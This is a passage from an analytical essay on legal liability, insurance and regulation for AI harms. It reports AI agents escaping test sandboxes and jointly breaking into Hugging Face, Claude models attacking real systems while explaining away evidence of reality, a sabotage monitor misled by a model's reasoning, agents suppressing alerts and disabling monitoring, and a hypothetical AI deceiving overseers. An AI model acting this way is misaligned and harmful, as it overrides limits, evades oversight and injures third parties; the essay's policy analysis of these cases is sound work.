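| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 decision to let the activity continue would probably help a plaintiff most, because staff had by then connected the activity to the test.

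### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic had comparable incidents with a simpler technical cause. In four cases, its Claude models attacked real outside systems during hacking exercises built by one evaluation partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, it changed its assessment and judged the models misaligned. It found that they had shown "biased reasoning" by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and "recklessness" by continuing the task even when this could cause harm.

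In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from several points in the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

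Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It also would not have happened if the models had stopped when they encountered signs of a real target. An injury can have more than one cause in law, so a developer can't dismiss the model's behavior by pointing to the faulty connection. The developer also needs to fix both the connection and the behavior, because the next barrier may fail too. In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

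Better monitoring may not be enough. Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's monitors might have caught its agents in July, but a developer can't assume that a model's account of its actions is accurate.

### California's complaint

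California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued the company in San Francisco on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively, removed protections while testing them, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

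OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

The two sides differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. California writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. In its August report, OpenAI says that an internal alert on July 19 revealed the attack and that it then informed Hugging Face. Even by that account, the alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

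One of the state's claims rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it promised secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 per violation.

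The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If it counted a million people who each saw a misleading statement, the penalty would be $5 billion. Neither sum would measure the harm to Hugging Face, so the penalty is a sanction and not a Pigouvian price. The court orders California wants may matter more to OpenAI than the money.

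### A public nuisance

California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. A private nuisance interferes with someone's use of their own land, as the confectioner's machinery did with the doctor's consulting room in Coase's example. If someone blocks a public road, each traveler may lose only a few minutes, so nobody has much reason to sue. The government can sue on everyone's behalf and ask a court to have the obstruction removed, which lawyers call abatement.

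California describes the harm as an economist might describe an externality. It argues that people, businesses and governments with internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. But the state wants OpenAI to stop creating the danger, whereas the external-cost approach would let OpenAI continue the experiments if it paid that cost.

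Public nuisance allows this because compensation works badly when a harm is continuing and spread across many people. A court would struggle to calculate what each business had spent on extra security because of OpenAI's tests, and an abatement order avoids that calculation. It also protects the public more than Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, under which OpenAI could impose the risk and pay for it. Even their property rule would let OpenAI buy the victims' consent, but a settlement with Hugging Face would not entitle OpenAI to keep endangering everyone else.

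Abatement can still cost a company money. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that three companies must help pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing its dangers. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly. But much of the danger from OpenAI's tests lies in what future agents might do, whereas the lead paint was already in the homes.

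OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's servers are private property, so breaking into them violates one company's rights, not a public right. California's best answer is that the agents could have attacked almost any connected computer. California also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked public information websites and a foreign government's health databases. The court would have to decide whether a danger to many private systems interferes with a public right. Florida also asks a court to abate a public nuisance in its consumer-protection suit over ChatGPT, but that suit concerns a product that people chose to use.

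Coase would have asked who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Hugging Face had flaws in its own systems, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed online. Suppose OpenAI could prevent such attacks by spending $5 million on monitoring, while 10,000 potential victims would have to spend $2,000 each, or $20 million in total. OpenAI should then pay for the monitoring. However, OpenAI expects other people to use similar models for deliberate attacks. If the potential victims need better security against those people anyway, only part of the $20 million is a cost of OpenAI's experiments.

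### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

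Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is common, but they don't excuse OpenAI, because a danger that every lab recognizes is easier to foresee. Each of Anthropic's incidents also involved models working alone, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated after its staff had received several warnings.

The lawsuit is at an early stage, and California has not yet had to prove its allegations. Bonta was still explaining the case to the public in his newsletter a week after filing it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

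### A model that nobody bought

Product liability would be a difficult basis for a claim by Hugging Face because it applies to those who sell or distribute products, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The EU's new directive similarly limits liability for products that nobody has placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face would not need to have been a customer, since bystanders can sue over defective products.

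GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but in a version without the safeguards that customers receive. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

The tests for a design defect fit poorly too. The consumer-expectations test is hard to apply because consumers had never heard of the model. Under the risk-utility test, Hugging Face could propose a model with more safeguards, but OpenAI would reply that it had removed the safeguards to measure what the model could do. Hugging Face's real complaint would be that OpenAI ran a dangerous experiment carelessly.

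### Judging the people who build AI

Negligence law deals with careless conduct more directly. Choi (2024) argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that product liability and strict liability draw attention to the technology and away from the people who design, test and maintain it. In a negligence case, the court examines what those people did. The claim does not require a sale or even a product. Choi doubted that AI is always a product, since teams continually manage it after release.

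Under Choi's account, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a legally recognized injury. OpenAI might answer that nobody could have predicted that agents would set up a message board and plan an attack together. Choi considered this kind of argument weak even before the incident. A developer can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an injury will happen, if it should have foreseen that general kind of harm. A break-in is a foreseeable result of letting hacking agents onto the internet.

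The standard of care would matter more. Courts normally ask what a reasonable developer would have done, and a whole industry can fall short of that standard. But doctors and lawyers can usually defend themselves by showing they followed an accepted practice in their profession. Choi thought this customary standard might suit AI while its methods are still changing quickly.

The customary standard would help OpenAI if other labs did not monitor their tests any better. Anthropic, for example, did not discover its January incident until August. Under the ordinary standard, OpenAI would have to explain why it used its monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on agents it was asking to hack.

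The different faults could also lead to different verdicts. OpenAI already knew how to monitor an agent's reasoning, so a jury could reasonably blame it for not doing so. Preventing misalignment through training is much harder, and Anthropic searched its training data without finding a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. If no developer knew how to train a safer model, OpenAI would not be negligent in its training, but it could still be negligent in its supervision. Under strict liability, it would have to pay in either case. Choi warned that such a rule would penalize developers without teaching them anything if they did not know how to avoid the harm at a reasonable cost.

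Negligence is less useful to California because it requires an injury. As Choi explains, risky conduct is not enough, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but hasn't committed negligence. If any of the 80 losses of control harmed no one, nobody would have a negligence claim over it. Hugging Face could also have trouble if its losses were mainly staff time and repairs, because courts often reject claims for purely economic loss, though they have made exceptions for data breaches. The state's claims don't require an injury that negligence law recognizes, so they can address a danger before it causes harm too large for any developer to pay for.

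### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the main model and, in August, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the pause to test its security and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on August 26. In the meantime, it was using smaller runs to gather evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked.

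OpenAI also began building sandboxes designed so that a single breach would not give an agent internet access. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June 27 activity might well have ended the test if a monitor had rated it severe enough.

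In the August report, OpenAI also promises clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Such rules might have brought the late May warnings to the right people. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

Delaying a training run until there is evidence of safety fits the design-failure approach, because the developer has to justify the system before anything goes wrong. But how well this precaution works depends on the quality of the evidence. Before July, OpenAI could have cited a tested sandbox and a team that received alerts, but neither stopped the agents.

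The changes may also affect the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that the danger California wants abated no longer exists. Bonta can reply that OpenAI could reverse its own policies whenever they became too expensive. According to the Associated Press, he has also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A court order would make at least some of the precautions compulsory, but judges would then have to decide how OpenAI should contain models that its own engineers have struggled to control.

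## Liability and insurance for catastrophic harm

An AI system could cause a disaster that costs more than its developer owns. A company that can't pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay for the risk of a disaster in advance. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a smaller harm reveals the risk of a disaster. He would combine them with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

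### Developers that cannot pay

In the earlier numerical example, a fix costing 200 cut the chance of a 5,000 harm from 10% to 2%. A strictly liable developer that could pay for the harm would make the fix, because it saves 400 in expected damages. A developer with only 2,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected damages are 200 without the fix and 40 with it. The fix saves it only 160, which is less than the fix costs, so the developer leaves it out. The developer would need assets of at least 2,500 for the fix to pay for itself.

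Negligence does slightly better here, because the fix would save the full 200 and the developer would just break even.

Limited assets also distort the decision to release a system. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay damages in full would not release the system that earns 250. A developer with only 2,000 in assets would release it without the fix because it would expect to pay 200 in damages and make a profit of 50, even though society would lose 250.

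If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the developer's expected damages for extinction are zero however likely it is. Victims of a smaller catastrophe might not receive full compensation either. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" sum unfair.

### Charging for near misses

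In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The participants become ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but it has also released a system that deceives people to reach its goals. The company could not have been confident beforehand that the deception would surface in a drug trial rather than in something much worse.

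Under Weil's proposal, the participants would receive punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the company risked. Suppose a flaw in a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion harm, which its developer could never pay for. The expected cost of that harm is $1 million. The same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million harm, which the developer can pay for. If the court adds $100 million to the damages in the smaller case, the developer has a 1% chance of paying it. That raises its expected liability by $1 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

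Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, $1 million. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, $10 million. *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected, which is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Dividing *CP* by *CT* gives 100, and multiplying that by *N* gives $100 million.

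The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If the same precautions cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this value across all compensable harms. If *EA* is 1, a plaintiff whose *EP* is 0.2 would receive $20 million in punitive damages instead of $100 million.

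The formula rewards developers for reducing the catastrophic risk itself. If the developer halves that risk, *N* falls to $500,000 and the punitive damages fall to $50 million. If the developer only makes the smaller harm half as likely, *CT* halves and the punitive damages rise to $200 million. The developer is then half as likely to pay twice as much, so its expected punitive damages stay the same.

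These results depend on treating *CT* as the harm expected beforehand. Weil defines it that way, but he also writes that courts would only need to estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. In the example, that harm is $10 million, so the punitive damages would be only $1 million. The developer would expect to pay 1% of that, or $10,000, for a risk that costs society $1 million.

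Weil's figures for the clinical trial have the same problem. He supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. But if the company had thought such a lawsuit only 10% likely, it would have expected to pay $200 million for the $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to make the expected payment equal the expected harm.

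For extinction, a court would also need to put a dollar value on the loss of humanity. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, Weil would charge its developer a millionth of that value. If the court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the charge would be $80 billion. Counting future generations could make it far larger.

### When there are few warnings

Punitive damages must rise as the smaller harm becomes less likely. In the table, the catastrophic risk is fixed at $1 million and the plaintiff's compensation at $10 million.

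| Chance of the smaller harm | Punitive damages needed | Multiple of the compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1,000 |

In the last row, the smaller harm is as unlikely as the catastrophe, and the punitive damages are as uncollectable as the damages they replace. The proposal therefore works only if a dangerous system usually first causes a harm for which the defendant can pay damages. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could do great damage would never lead to a lawsuit in which punitive damages could be collected.

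Weil accepts this limit. In a discussion below his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that developers might try to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the danger. The formula makes this unprofitable unless they eliminate every warning, in which case they pay nothing. Weil doubts that warnings will be rare but gives little evidence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is one example of a costly but affordable warning.

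### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

A jury would have to decide how likely the catastrophe had been. If one expert witness put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages in the main example would be $1 billion or $10 million, depending on which expert the jury believed.

Experts have no reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the five years to late 2030. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organizations and governments took no additional precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that this figure reflects expert belief and is not a calibrated frequency. It also covers all AI systems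 together, while a court would need to know the risk from one developer's decision.

Weil suggests estimating that risk by testing the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. Multiplying the two chances by the harm, then adding up the results for all the routes, would give a minimum for *N*, because evaluators might have missed some routes. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the minimum would be too low.

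Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, since any program to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. But this advantage is limited, because Weil also wants the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release. The accident may show jurors which dangers to examine, but it can't change the probability they assign to them.

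Regulators can also often use a rougher estimate of the risk. Suppose a monitor costs $20,000 and would halve the risk of the $10 billion catastrophe. It is worth installing if the risk without it is above 1 in 250,000. A regulator could therefore require it whichever of the two witnesses was right, while a court setting punitive damages would have to choose between their figures.

### Legal obstacles

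Under negligence, victims must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and courts don't treat the decision not to build a system as a precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability instead, arguing that the most advanced AI development is abnormally dangerous. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so he wants developers to have a reason to look for new precautions as well as adopt known ones.

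Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil answers that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize benefits that developers can't charge for. In the earlier example of a system with 100 in unpaid public benefits, a subsidy of 100 would bring the system back to market, but the government would have to know how large those benefits were.

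Proving causation is another obstacle, because victims may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than damage from greenhouse gases, so he prefers liability to a tax on AI risk. He concedes that some harms have no traceable cause. For example, if Meta released an open model that helped Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI might rush to release something dangerous, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil therefore thinks open models may need direct regulation.

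The law on punitive damages would need the largest change. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, which a victim of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not occur. He argues that state courts could change the law on both points, because one purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that ordinary damages would not. But courts could not easily do so for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is more likely.

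A state legislature could not remove every limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The award is ten times the compensation in the main example and 200 times in Weil's clinical trial. Weil notes that some courts have allowed high multiples. His economic case for them is reasonable, but a developer would have strong grounds for an appeal.

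Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that years or decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most claims settle without creating a precedent. Weil wants legislatures to announce the rules before the first case, because developers respond to the damages they expect. Liability in one country would still do little to restrain a developer in another unless governments agreed to enforce each other's judgments.

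### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. Suppose the developer with 2,000 had to insure against the full harm of 5,000. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be 500 without the fix and 100 with it. The fix would save 400 in premiums, so the developer would make it. This works only if the insurer can verify the fix. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would compensate victims without making systems safer.

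Insurance also brings in a company that is less enthusiastic about the product and stands to lose money if the developer's managers underestimate the danger or wrongly expect no warnings. A developer could not release the system without finding affordable insurance or raising enough capital to cover the risk itself. Weil calls this something of a hybrid, because it takes effect before any harm occurs.

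Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and they have few for advanced AI. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

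Other insurers have begun to cover AI risks. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay certain legal claims when an AI tool such as a chatbot performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. These products are designed for ordinary business losses, so they are weak evidence that anyone would insure a catastrophe.

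Weil's rule would make developers bear the consequences of the missing data, because an insurer that can't estimate a risk will charge a lot or refuse to cover it. This would protect the public but may also block safe systems whose developers can't prove they are safe. Only the richest companies could cover themselves. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect by greatly raising the cost of insurance.

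California and New York generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. If these states adopted Weil's proposal without changing that rule, compulsory insurance would not cover the punitive damages meant to represent catastrophic risk.

### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry once had a similar shortage of data. In 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million for each power plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

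The industry has since taken over the government's share. Since 2024, owners of large plants have had to carry $500 million in private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute, up to about $166 million for each large reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to pay for anything beyond that. In a serious accident, the plant's owner gives up several legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In 2024, Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

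The second layer of nuclear accident insurance gives each owner a reason to care about the safety of other companies' reactors. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would do the same for AI by making the leading developers share the cost of each other's catastrophic failures. The companies might then share safety research they would otherwise keep private. But a company with a good safety record would have to help pay for the failures of rivals it could not control.

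Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Weil disagrees because the cap moves the cost of the worst accidents to the public. The earlier example supports Weil's point about incentives. If a law capped liability at 2,000, every developer would behave as if it were judgment-proof. Even a developer that could pay 5,000 would save only 160 by making the fix, so it would leave the fix out.

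Nuclear regulators reduce this problem by setting detailed safety rules. Weil thinks this works for power plants because engineers know how to make them safe, but that no regulator could write equivalent rules for the most capable AI systems. Price-Anderson has an advantage over his proposal in compensating victims, because it sets aside money for the victims of a large accident, while punitive damages go to the victims of smaller ones.

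### State laws on catastrophic risk

Three states now impose duties on the developers of the most advanced models before any harm occurs. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's Senate Bill 53 as the first such law in the country. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Illinois passed its law in May 2026 by votes of 52–5 and 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

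| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

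The New York penalties come from BillTrack50 (2026), and its reporting deadline from Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce these risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

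These are duties to prevent harm, as under the design-failure approach, but the developer largely chooses the standard. California doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards it needs. A developer could comply by following a lax framework, but could be fined for adopting a stricter one and falling short of it. The largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so it would seldom exceed the cost of an expensive safeguard.

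The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual outside audit of whether a developer has substantially complied with its obligations. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must use unredacted documents. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit doesn't assess whether the model is safe enough to release. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York initially passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

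The duty to report incidents leaves out many near misses. In California and Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that damaged only computers might therefore go unreported, although courts and insurers would need to know about such warnings under Weil's proposal.

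The California and Illinois laws do not compensate victims. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under either law, and the Illinois law gives individuals no right to sue. However, the California law's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so a victim can still sue for negligence. A developer's published framework could support such a claim by showing which precautions the developer considered necessary.

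As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would give AI developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage if private organizations approved by the state certified their systems. Certification would be voluntary, but this protection would give developers a reason to seek it. However, the more protection a certificate gave, the less reason a developer would have to fix dangers that the certifier had missed. Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient. The Illinois audit avoids the first problem because passing it gives the developer no general protection from lawsuits.

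### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better. For the most advanced AI, some favor liability and others favor regulation.

| Consideration | Favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Mostly liability | Developers know their own models better than officials do |
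| Whether the injurer could pay for the harm | Regulation | A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns |
| Whether victims would sue | Regulation | Some may never learn that AI was involved, and after extinction nobody could sue |
| Administrative costs | Mostly liability | Courts act only after harm, while regulators must supervise safe developers too |

The first consideration is less clear than it appears in the table. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but OpenAI's staff missed warnings about their own agents. An official who sees reports from every developer may recognize a pattern that no single company would notice. Administrative costs could also favor regulation if each lawsuit required a long dispute over the probability of a catastrophe.

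Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know each company's risk and some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay. A rule can require precautions that are worthwhile for nearly every developer, including those that could not pay for a disaster. Liability then gives a developer with unusually high risks a reason to do more, provided it has enough money to lose.

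The title of Weil's essay overstates his disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill gaps, including defenses against hacking by foreign governments. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but would keep liability even under strong rules. Weil's priority makes sense for harms a developer can pay for, because the developer usually knows best how to prevent them. His priority is harder to defend for extinction, where the incentive liability gives developers depends on smaller accidents happening first and on juries correctly estimating what those accidents revealed.
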